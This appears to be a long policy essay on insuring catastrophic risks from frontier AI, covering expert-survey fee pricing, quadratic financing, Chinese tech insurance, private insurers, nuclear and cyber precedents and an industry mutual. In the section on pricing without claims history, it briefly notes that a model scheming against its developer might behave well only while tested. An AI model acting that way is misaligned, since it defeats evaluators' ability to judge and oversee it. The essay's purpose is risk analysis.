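Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will pick each one. Someone who picks answer *a* then gets this score:

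score = ln(*x*ₐ / *y*ₐ) + Σₖ *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer *k*, *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the predictions of that share, and *p*ₖ is this respondent's own prediction. The sum runs over all the answers. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

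Suppose the experts have to choose between two estimates of the chance that a training run leads to the $500 billion disaster.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| 1 in a million | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

Only a minority gave the more alarming answer, but it earns the higher score because it was more common than respondents predicted. If every respondent had predicted 25% for the alarming answer and 75% for the other, each would have a prediction score of −0.05, and the total scores would be 0.42 for those who gave the alarming answer and −0.28 for the rest. These totals cancel out when weighted by the number of people in each group, so most of these experts would owe the government money unless it added a fixed payment.

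This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who accepts the 1-in-1,000 estimate will expect more colleagues to share it than an expert who rejects it would. She therefore expects the average prediction of how many share it to be too low, so she expects to score best by answering honestly.

The mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions. The number of respondents must be very large. They must agree on how opinions would be spread if the risk were high and if it were low, and differ only in the evidence each has seen. The payment must be the only consequence of their answer that they care about. Each must also expect most of the others to be honest. The second assumption is doubtful because experts on AI risk disagree about much more than the evidence. Trout says the available experiments fit the theory but the method needs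 more testing.

The method also depends on experts not knowing each other's answers in advance. If everyone already knew that 40% would say 1 in 1,000, everyone would predict 40%, the information score would be ln(1) = 0, and an honest answer would earn nothing extra. Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand. This helps, but researchers already publish large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, including one that his paper cites.

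Even a method that gets every expert to answer honestly reveals only what they believe. If they have all overlooked the same danger, the figure they report will be too low.

Someone also has to turn the answers into one probability, and Trout does not say how. In the example above, officials could multiply the fee by a thousand through their choice of method, without changing anyone's answer. The median answer is 1 in a million, which gives a fee of $500,000 for the $500 billion disaster. The mean is about 1 in 2,500, which gives $200 million. Prelec's reasoning suggests trusting the surprisingly common answer, 1 in 1,000, which gives $500 million.

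Collusion is another danger. Suppose there are 100 respondents, and everyone expects 10% of them to answer "1 in a million". Eight of the 80 honest respondents do, but the other 20 have secretly agreed to give that answer too, which raises its share to 28%. That answer then scores ln(0.28/0.10) = 1.03, while the honest majority's answer scores ln(0.72/0.90) = −0.22, so the government would pay the liars a bonus.

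The ring's effect on the fee depends on how officials combine the answers. If they use the surprisingly common answer, the ring cuts the fee from about $500 million to $500,000. If they use the mean, the fee falls from $450 million to $360 million. If they use the median, the fee doesn't change. But in the earlier example the median did not reflect the answers of a well-informed 40%, so using it to protect against a ring loses information that the survey was supposed to collect.

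Trout would make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. These are sensible defences against a written agreement, but they would do less against a tacit one, because the same few frontier developers would answer the survey every year. A developer that raised its rivals' fees one year could expect them to raise its own the next. "Independent" is also hard to define in a field where many experts have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

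### Turning the fees into safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. A developer that pays for such research gets only part of the benefit, because its competitors can use the results. Developers therefore tend to spend too little and hope that others will spend more.

His remedy is quadratic financing, a way of matching private contributions that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. Developers and research institutions propose projects, and developers contribute to the ones they like. To find a project's total budget, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

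total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula therefore sends public money to projects that several developers value, even if each gives little.

The match is sized to give each developer a reason to contribute as much as would be best for the group. With four equal contributors, an extra dollar from one of them adds about four dollars to the project. If that developer gets a quarter of the benefit, its gain from contributing the dollar equals the whole group's gain from a dollar of research.

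A dishonest developer could divide its $4 million among four front organisations and turn it into $16 million. Several developers could also agree to contribute to one another's projects just to collect the match. Trout recognises both dangers and asks for basic defences, but these would have to be quite good because the reward for cheating is so large.

He expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers will back whatever lowers their fees. But developers have little reason to contribute to a project that looks for new dangers, because discovering one may raise every developer's fee. The government would have to fund that work separately.

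Fees spent on research are also unavailable to compensate victims. Trout's scheme does not need a large reserve, because the government can tax and borrow after a disaster, but the fees then mainly discourage risky behavior, and taxpayers still provide the guarantee.

### Politics and flat fees

Politicians could interfere with the fee when they decide where the threshold lies, what value to put on a death and who counts as an expert. The developers who pay the fee would be few, rich and well organised, and Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy. Some industry officials have already asked for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times, and they presumably do not want an expensive one.

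A defender of the scheme can answer that a survey, not officials, sets the most disputed number, and that fixing the scale for a year makes quiet favours difficult. Trout also wants an expiry date, or a mechanism that makes developers bear more of the risk as they become able to, so Congress would have to review the scheme. These features would probably restrain an agency, but they would not stop Congress from capping the fee by law. Still, developers now pay nothing for the rescue they can expect, so even a fee that lobbyists had cut in half would be an improvement.

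By 2025 Trout had become more sceptical of the state. He wrote that governments struggle to charge for risk and recommended compulsory cover from a specialised private insurer, ideally a mutual. He had joined an insurance company by then, but the record of the flood, terrorism and nuclear programmes supports his view.

Charging everyone the same rate can avoid a political fight over risk. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress put into operation after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, has drawn much of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil. The tax is easy to collect, but the same tax applies whether a barrel travels on a well-run tanker or a badly run one, so it gives nobody a reason to prevent a spill.

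Defenders of such funds reply that the tax does not have to do this, because the law also makes polluters pay. The fund can pay for a clean-up quickly and then recover the money from the polluter. This works when the polluter is rich enough. Trout concludes from a brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill that the responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services and money at first, but received little government charity in the end. But a developer with $20 billion cannot repay $500 billion, so for a catastrophic release, liability would not make up for a flat-fee fund's weakness on prevention.

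### When the guarantor is also a customer

A government that guarantees AI releases would also use AI in its offices, police forces and army. It may therefore want a dangerous model released soon, even though a guarantor should want the release delayed. It could set a low fee for a favoured supplier, or threaten a high one if a developer refused a contract.

The government that guarantees a developer might also own shares in it. Cowen pointed out in Conversations with Tyler that the US government has been taking stakes in Intel and in lithium and rare-earth companies, and asked how OpenAI was planning for the possibility of the government doing the same with it. Altman said he could see the government getting more involved. A state that owned part of a developer would lose money on its shares whenever it raised the fee for guaranteeing that developer.

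Defenders can say that this conflict already exists. The government buys models now and would probably pay for a disaster now, so a formal guarantee would at least make someone consider the cost. The government could also give the buying and the guaranteeing to separate bodies, and a survey of outside experts would make it harder to favour a supplier. The separation would need some care, because the Department of Homeland Security, which Trout suggests for valuing disasters, uses AI systems itself.

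### One price for every developer

A single guarantor's mistakes affect everyone at once. Suppose the real chance of the $500 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000, but the survey estimate is 1 in 10,000. The fee is then $50 million instead of $500 million. The $100 million precaution that halves the risk saves a developer $25 million in fees instead of $250 million, so every developer in the country turns it down. Overestimating the risk would make safe models unaffordable, and developers would have no other guarantor to ask.

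Competing insurers would at least make different mistakes. A defender of a state guarantor can reply that these mistakes would not average out, because developers would buy from the cheapest insurer, which is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who made the largest error. But insurers know about this problem, and Trout thinks the surviving ones have learned to charge more when a risk is uncertain. The objection is therefore fair for inexperienced insurers but weaker for established ones.

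A yearly fee can also go out of date. The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly ten hours in 2026, according to a Gallagher Re analysis that CSIS cites. If a new model changed the danger in February, developers might keep paying the old fee until winter. The government could run the survey more often, or repeat it after a serious incident, but either would make it harder for developers to plan.

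### Losses beyond the state's means

A state can also be judgment-proof. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either, so they lose their usual financial reason for running such a programme. Officials would never have to explain a deficit caused by setting the fee for extinction risk too low, as they eventually do when they underprice flood insurance. The fee would therefore be hardest to defend against lobbying where it matters most, on existential risks.

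Common Dreams takes this as an argument against relying on compensation at all. It says insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, so only regulation beforehand, including a legal power to halt an activity, will work for catastrophic or existential harm. Yet it also asks for public financial backstops. Trout's fee, a tax on danger, also applies before any harm occurs, but a developer with enough money could pay it and go ahead, whereas refusing permission would stop the release.

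A more ordinary limit is that the guarantor may not pay for losses abroad. If a model released in California helped someone start an outbreak in India, the American government might be able but unwilling to compensate the victims. The scheme could still charge the developer for that harm if officials counted foreign deaths when they estimated a disaster's cost. But Congress would have to agree to make American AI more expensive for the benefit of people who cannot vote in American elections.

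### China's technology insurance

China's government has done more than the United States' to shape AI insurance, though for a different purpose. On 2 March 2026, four government agencies published guidelines on "sci-tech insurance", with 20 measures in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) presents them as part of the drive for technological self-reliance. The agencies ask for better ways to share the risks of major technical projects, and for simpler and cheaper policies for small technology firms.

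AI is one of the priority sectors, along with computer chips, quantum technology and nuclear fusion, according to CSIS. The guidelines also call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

Xinhua says this kind of insurance covered about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of risk in 2025. That total includes all technology, not just AI, and the state has not promised to pay it. According to CSIS, premiums rose 44% that year, compared with about 7.4% for the insurance industry overall.

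The government can act through the People's Insurance Company of China (PICC), a state-controlled company that is the country's largest property and casualty insurer. PICC has piloted a policy for generative AI that covers claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and damage to reputations. It also sells robot insurance, which Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* describes as covering both damage to the machine and liability to third parties. Insurers introduced robot insurance because accident and liability risks were holding back the large-scale use of robots.

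CSIS contrasts this with American insurers' retreat and concludes that Beijing is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. It also warns that the Chinese system depends on conditions Americans would not want, such as state control of the major insurers and limited exposure to lawsuits. Liability cover is cheaper to provide where few people sue, so PICC's willingness to sell it does not show that the state is better at judging the risk.

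A state-controlled insurer that is supposed to help an industry grow has a reason to keep premiums low, and low premiums do little to discourage carelessness. Faster adoption may justify this weaker deterrent for copyright claims and damaged robots. The guidelines provide no guarantee for losses from catastrophic releases. If a Chinese model caused an epidemic or a long blackout, its victims would depend, as Americans do, on a rescue for which no one had been charged a premium.

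## Private insurers, syndicates and an industry mutual

A private insurer that underprices a risk pays for the mistake out of its own capital, so it has a reason to examine a developer closely before covering a release. It also has a reason to write exclusions, hire lawyers or refuse cover. Private insurance can therefore make a developer more careful or merely protect the insurer, depending a good deal on how the market works.

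The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work without legal liability. If a developer owes its victims nothing, it has no liability to insure and its insurer has no claims to prevent.

### How an insurer can make a developer safer

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover for a release next month. The insurer would start with an inspection. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which covers US reactor operators against claims from the public, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and regularly inspects plants, according to Trout. An AI insurer could hire people to attack the model. It could also check who can copy the weights, how quickly the company can switch the model off, and what its logs record.

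The insurer then quotes a premium, say $30 million. A better filter against requests for malware would cost the developer $4 million a year. If the insurer expects the filter to prevent a sixth of the claims and takes $5 million off the premium, the developer saves money by installing it.

When a precaution is hard to price, an insurer can make it a condition of cover. Cyber insurers do this with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could insist on defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. To set such a condition, an insurer has to know that the precaution is worth having, but not exactly how many claims it will prevent.

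Trout argues, citing experiments in health insurance, that even a small deductible can improve behaviour by more than its size suggests. That is harder to believe of a company with $20 billion, for which a $10 million deductible is 0.05% of its money.

The insurer can also refuse cover. If the law doesn't require it, the developer may go ahead uninsured but may lose customers or lenders who want to see a policy.

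Once the policy begins, the insurer saves money on every claim it prevents, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to offer advice. After an accident, it can learn what went wrong. Trout and colleagues want insurers to demand a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity. The other main example in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers set up in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. Road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the century, though better roads and better medicine must account for some of that.

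An insurer can have a stronger reason to fund this work than its customers do. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't catch fire. Similarly, an insurer that covered all the frontier developers would gain whenever any of them adopted a safety technique it had paid for.

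Insurance can also create new risks. Kidnappers may ask for more when they know an insurer will pay, and the same problem arises with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files until they are paid. A thief who had copied a model's weights might make a similar demand of a developer with extortion cover.

### Pricing without a history of claims

Insurers normally calculate premiums from past claims. AI catastrophes have produced no claims, so Trout and colleagues propose using the results of model evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data". They compare this with penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a company's network before criminals do.

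Here is how a test result could become a premium, with invented figures. Attackers try 10,000 times a year to use a model for a serious cyberattack. Its safeguards fail in 2% of attempts, one failure in 400 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $200 million. The expected loss is then:

10,000 × 0.02 × 1/400 × $200 million = $100 million a year

If the developer cuts the failure rate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the insurer can cut the premium without waiting years for claims to confirm the improvement. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers could never do this with nuclear power, because nobody can cheaply stress-test a working reactor. Insurers also already know the cost of some consequences, such as a copyright lawsuit.

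But the test measures only one of the four numbers. The insurer has to guess how many people will attack, how often a failure leads to a claim, and (for a new kind of attack) how much the damage will cost. The measured failure rate is also uncertain. If none of the testers' 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate the expected loss would be $15 million a year, so a perfect score does not justify a premium near zero. Real attackers may also be more skilful than the testers, and a model that schemes against its developer might behave well only during the test.

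AI is improving so fast that past claims, where they exist, are a poor guide to future losses. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a claim from three years ago would involve a model that could handle tasks only 1/512 as long as today's. Nobody knows how losses grow with task length, but an insurer that assumed they stayed constant would be taking a large risk.

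Insurers usually enter a new market by selling a little cover, collecting claims data and expanding as the statistics improve. Trout and colleagues think this will fail for frontier AI because the statistics will always lag behind the models. An insurer could instead sell shorter policies, or keep the right to test each new model the developer releases and change the premium. Developers would dislike both, since they could not be sure of next quarter's premium.

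Insurers have priced rare disasters with very little data before. A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest official American estimate was then one in every 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure to be closer. Premiums normally include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than better informed, but caution is almost as useful to anyone who needs the insurer to be solvent after an accident.

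Insurers fared much worse with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They had been including terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and they lost $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices enormously. The premium per dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of. He recommends that insurers and governments hold regular exercises to imagine new disasters. This seems sensible, although such exercises will always miss some possible AI disasters.

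### Five estimates of one risk

Suppose the model's true expected loss is $100 million a year, as in the calculation above, and five insurers each estimate it. Their estimates are right on average, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $40 million.

If each insurer offers cover at its own estimate and the developer takes the cheapest, the price averages only about $53 million, when the right price is $100 million. This underpricing is the winner's curse, and it affects safety as well as the insurer's profits. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million at the right price but only about $27 million at the lower one. If the precaution cost $40 million, the developer would turn it down because the insurer had underpriced the cover.

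A careful bidder corrects for this before bidding, because winning would mean that its four competitors thought the risk was worse. With these figures, each insurer should add about $47 million to its estimate, which brings the average winning price back to $100 million. The correction has to grow with the number of bidders, from about $23 million with two to about $62 million with ten.

Adding the $47 million works only if every insurer does it. If four insurers add it and a newcomer doesn't, the newcomer wins about 55% of the time, at an average price of $76 million. It then loses $24 million a year on average until it corrects its pricing or runs out of capital. Trout expects some insurers to underprice new AI cover deliberately to win customers and collect claims data, which would have the same effect.

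The correction also leaves the price fairly unpredictable. Averaging the five estimates would do better, as would a price that a majority of the insurers would accept:

| How the price is set | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five estimates | $53 million | $27 million |
| Lowest of five, after each adds $47 million | $100 million | $27 million |
| Lowest price that three of the five would accept | $100 million | $21 million |
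| Average of all five estimates | $100 million | $18 million |

The first two rows give the price in a market of competing insurers. The third row resembles a subscription market, like the one at Lloyd's of London, where a broker takes a large risk to a lead underwriter. The lead sets the price and terms, and other syndicates each take a percentage until the whole risk is covered. If no syndicate will take more than a third, the broker needs at least three to accept. Because one optimistic syndicate can't cover the risk alone, most of the winner's curse disappears.

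It does so only if the followers make their own estimates. If they trust the lead and sign, the broker can look for the most optimistic lead and get the whole risk covered at about $53 million.

Sharing a risk also weakens each syndicate's reason to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million and prevents $15 million of expected claims. A lead syndicate with 20% of the risk saves only $3 million in claims, so it will skip the inspection unless the followers share the cost. Competition between insurers has a similar effect, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer the next year to a competitor that offers a lower premium for the improved risk.

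One specialist insurer would keep the whole benefit of the inspection and have no competitor to undercut it. Trout cites evidence, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. He also mentions research that credits the concentrated kidnap insurance market with keeping ransoms from encouraging more kidnapping. A monopoly can overcharge its customers, however. One solution is a mutual, which returns any surplus to the policyholders who own it.

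A single insurer would get the accurate price in the last row of the table only if it commissioned several estimates, kept the teams apart and averaged the results. If it relied on one team of analysts, the standard deviation would still be $40 million. Averaging also cannot remove an error that the teams share. If half of the variance in each estimate came from a common source, such as the same misleading test, the standard deviation of the average would be $31 million instead of $18 million.

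### Storage tanks and polluters

The best evidence that private insurance can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, the US government required the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered these owners for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, the legislature closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

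*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other two states. The paper estimates that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost roughly $400 million to clean up.

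Private premiums gave owners a financial reason to choose safer tanks. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the premium savings from a double-walled tank had a present value of more than $5,300, while the tank cost only about $3,000 extra. For a typical set of bare steel tanks from 1975, two insurers asked $3,800 and $5,610 a year, and a third refused coverage.

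About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, and the rest came from sites that eventually closed. The sites that stayed open got rid of more of their old tanks than their counterparts in the other states. Among the sites that closed, Michigan's were more prone to leaks, and they shut sooner after the change. Insurance therefore worked partly by getting the owners who stayed in business to take more care and partly by pushing leak-prone sites to close.

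The comparison is imperfect because Michigan's tanks were older and leaked more to begin with, so they had more room to improve. But the leak rate at Michigan's active sites also fell more in proportion, by 34% compared with 22% in Illinois. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks to protect their premiums, but Yin and colleagues doubt this because the fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day and a later buyer would test the soil.

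The study also compares two pricing systems as much as it compares private and public cover, so a state fund that charged more for old steel tanks might have achieved the same reduction. Still, the state funds had trouble being strict. A federal official told the researchers that, from what he had heard, fund managers often paid owners who had broken the technical rules. Legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and the polluted ground still had to be cleaned up. A state guarantor of AI would face the same pressure to pay after a disaster.

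According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover, and insurers took their safety records into account. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar rule for AI might push out small developers. That would reduce competition, but it would improve safety if those developers were taking risks whose losses would fall on others.

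The Chinese evidence is less encouraging. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used differences in when places adopted pollution liability insurance to study its effects. They found that adoption significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat polluted water, as moral hazard predicts.

Results were more mixed in the city of Shenzhen, which required circuit board manufacturers and electroplaters to buy such cover. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (*Journal of Risk and Insurance*, June 2026), Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. The rule cut environmental violations by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%. But only about half of the firms obeyed it, and those that bought insurance had about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't.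 The researchers see signs of moral hazard in that difference but say premium-based incentives worked against it. Since the uninsured firms had fewer violations, some of the overall improvement may have had another cause, such as closer attention from officials.

Trout reads the pollution studies as evidence that insurance can encourage carelessness about small, frequent harms but reduce rare catastrophes. He counts tank leaks among the catastrophes, although he defines a catastrophe as causing more than $100 million of damage and an average tank leak costs $125,000 to clean up. Tanks also leak often enough for insurers to learn which kinds are dangerous. The tank study is therefore good evidence for pricing by risk, but little evidence about whether insurers can price a disaster that has never happened.

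### The nuclear insurers

Nuclear power is a closer match, because serious accidents are rare and very expensive. It has two specialist insurers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of insurance companies that share the risk, covers liability to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, covers damage to the operators' own plants.

ANI uses its inspections to give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout cites research showing that this factor correlates with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that normally keeps the index private. The insurer therefore seems able to tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but the correlation does not show that the surcharges made any plant safer.

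American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. After the accident, plant owners saw that one operator's carelessness could turn the public against them all, so the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections influence NEIL's premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

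Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals prevent accidents better than insurers owned by outside investors. He writes in his 2026 article that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is hard to separate from INPO's, or from that of a regulator who can revoke a plant's licence. NEIL's members also insure their own reactors and would lose their own property in an accident. An AI mutual would mainly cover harm to strangers, where Trout himself says moral hazard is usually greater.

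### The record in cybersecurity

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance is the better guide to AI. Insurers have sold cyber cover for more than two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it has done little to make customers more secure. They expanded on their argument a month later.

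Cyber insurers' first obstacle was a lack of data. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers did not foresee the surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

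Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Their long questionnaires often didn't show whether a company had set up its encryption or authentication properly, and a more thorough inspection might have driven customers to less demanding competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that invested in security often got no discount.

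Insurers didn't know which precautions worked best either, partly because of their own lawyers. After an attack, the lawyers an insurer supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, since a victim might use that record in court. This reduced the insurer's liability but kept everyone from learning how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI and would rather governments required companies to report risks and incidents, though they do not claim that regulators will find it easy to choose the right safeguards.

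Trout replied to them in January 2026. He works for an AI insurer, but says he finished the underlying research before he joined. He first argues that cyber insurers have begun to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and they agree on certain controls to require, such as multi-factor authentication.

He also argues that even crude premiums are useful. If a premium rises with a company's size and the scale on which it deploys a model, the company has a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. But such a premium, like a fee based on computing power alone, does not fall when the company adds safeguards.

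Trout cites 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, as evidence that insurers can price cyber risk overall. NotPetya alone caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims came to only 32.4% of premiums that year. Insurers therefore collected enough to cover their claims, though they may have done so partly by excluding the worst cases. The figure isn't evidence that their customers suffered fewer attacks, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff doubted.

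The two sides largely agree about the lawyers. Trout wants rules that force companies to disclose incidents. He also wants strict liability for catastrophes, under which a developer would gain much less by hiding evidence of carelessness. He compares this with the laws of the 1910s that made employers pay for workers' injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although machinery and working practices also improved.

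His best answer to the cyber evidence is that frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Inspecting thousands of small businesses closely would cost more than it was worth, but an insurer with $2 billion at stake on one company can afford to keep a permanent team there. If the law required cover and only one insurer provided it, the developer couldn't escape inspection by switching insurers. But the insurer still wouldn't know which safeguards work. It could pay for research to find out, but might require the wrong safeguards in the meantime.

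### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout's 2025 framework turns these lessons into a test for any industry. He first asks what would make the industry's firms too careless without insurance, because the answer determines how much insurers could help. He then asks whether insurers are likely to help, given the customers, the risk, the type of insurer and the market structure.

Frontier AI scores highly on the first part. Developers are judgment-proof and expect a rescue. They are also racing for market share, and the safety research they fund helps their competitors too. An accident at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, so each is tempted to leave caution to the others. Many are young companies whose founders are unusually optimistic.

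Trout adds the unilateralist's curse, which is similar to the winner's curse. If five well-meaning developers each judge whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, the most optimistic one will release it first. If that developer is wrong, the mistake affects everyone, even if the other four judged correctly.

Trout sees less need for insurers to police harm to a product's own customers, who can often see that it is unreliable and buy another. Outsiders cannot protect themselves by switching products, and neither customers nor small claims give a developer much warning of a catastrophe. Insurance is therefore most useful for large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. Insurers also prefer to exclude those risks, so he thinks the government has to intervene.

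He warns against a broad, shallow mandate that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims. The largest companies would use pure captives, which are insurers that they own. Google and Microsoft already have them. A pure captive moves money from one part of a company to another, and its managers are unlikely to refuse cover for a model that their parent company wants to release.

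Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate with these features:

- only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy cover, and only for named catastrophic risks;
- each would need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and pure captives would not count.

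Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told him that a few of them might provide a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, whereas a typical cyber policy costs 0.05–0.5% of its limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

The plan relies on that failure to push developers to form a mutual. They would share the cost of safety research and lend the mutual some of their engineers, as nuclear operators do. If they couldn't agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool like ANI. Trout expects the association to cost more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would, which should encourage developers to cooperate. Trout and colleagues also list a developers' mutual as one possible way to cover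 the largest AI risks. They think ordinary policies worth billions could exist by 2030 if insurers work together.

The $2 billion limit is small compared with the disasters that justify the scheme. In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion loss. It would reduce the mutual's expected claims by only $1 million, and a $1 million discount would not persuade the developer to take the precaution. The mutual could still make the precaution a condition of cover, but it would need a reason to care about losses above its limit, perhaps the industry's shared reputation. Trout also thinks that safety efforts probably stop increasing once the sum at stake is large enough, but he doesn't say how large.

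The mutual would have few members, so one accident could exhaust its funds. If it had five equal members and no reserves, and one member went bankrupt after causing a $2 billion loss, the other four would owe $500 million each. This risk would give members a strong reason to monitor one another, and would give a prospective member a reason to hesitate before joining four companies it considers reckless.

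A negligence rule could also undermine the mutual by discouraging it from looking for better safeguards. Courts applying such a rule tend to compare a developer's behaviour with the normal practice of its industry. If the mutual discovered a better safeguard, it would raise that standard and make all its members easier to sue. Trout therefore wants strict liability to accompany the mandate.

Lawmakers would also need to define "mutual" carefully. The ban on pure captives would not cover a group captive owned by two friendly developers, which could look like a mutual on paper but supervise its owners about as loosely as a pure captive would.

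### One insurer for the whole industry

Trout expects the mandate to produce a single private insurer, either a mutual or an association, and considers that an advantage. Nuclear insurance developed in much the same way. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019), said that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the US". American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has a monopoly on some of the compulsory liability cover and also provides reinsurance for NEIL.

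A monopoly mutual would pass any pricing mistake on to every developer at once, as a single public guarantor would. Unlike the state, the mutual would have to pay for its mistakes with its own money, up to the policy limit.

The mutual's owners would also be competitors. They could use a safety condition to delay a rival's model, or agree to keep conditions light because all of them wanted to release quickly. Trout answers that no single policyholder would control the board, and that American antitrust law, though it exempts insurers from many of its rules, would still bar the mutual from arbitrarily excluding a developer. These protections mainly address the danger to rivals. To prevent lax conditions, he relies on the required financial rating, which the mutual would risk losing if it charged too little. But a rating agency would judge whether the mutual could pay $2 billion, and a mutual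 with plenty of capital could pass that test while its members released models that might cause far greater losses.

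## Layering private cover, industry pools and a state backstop

Losses above a mutual's limit need another payer. Insurers usually provide one through a coverage tower, in which each layer pays once the layer below has run out.

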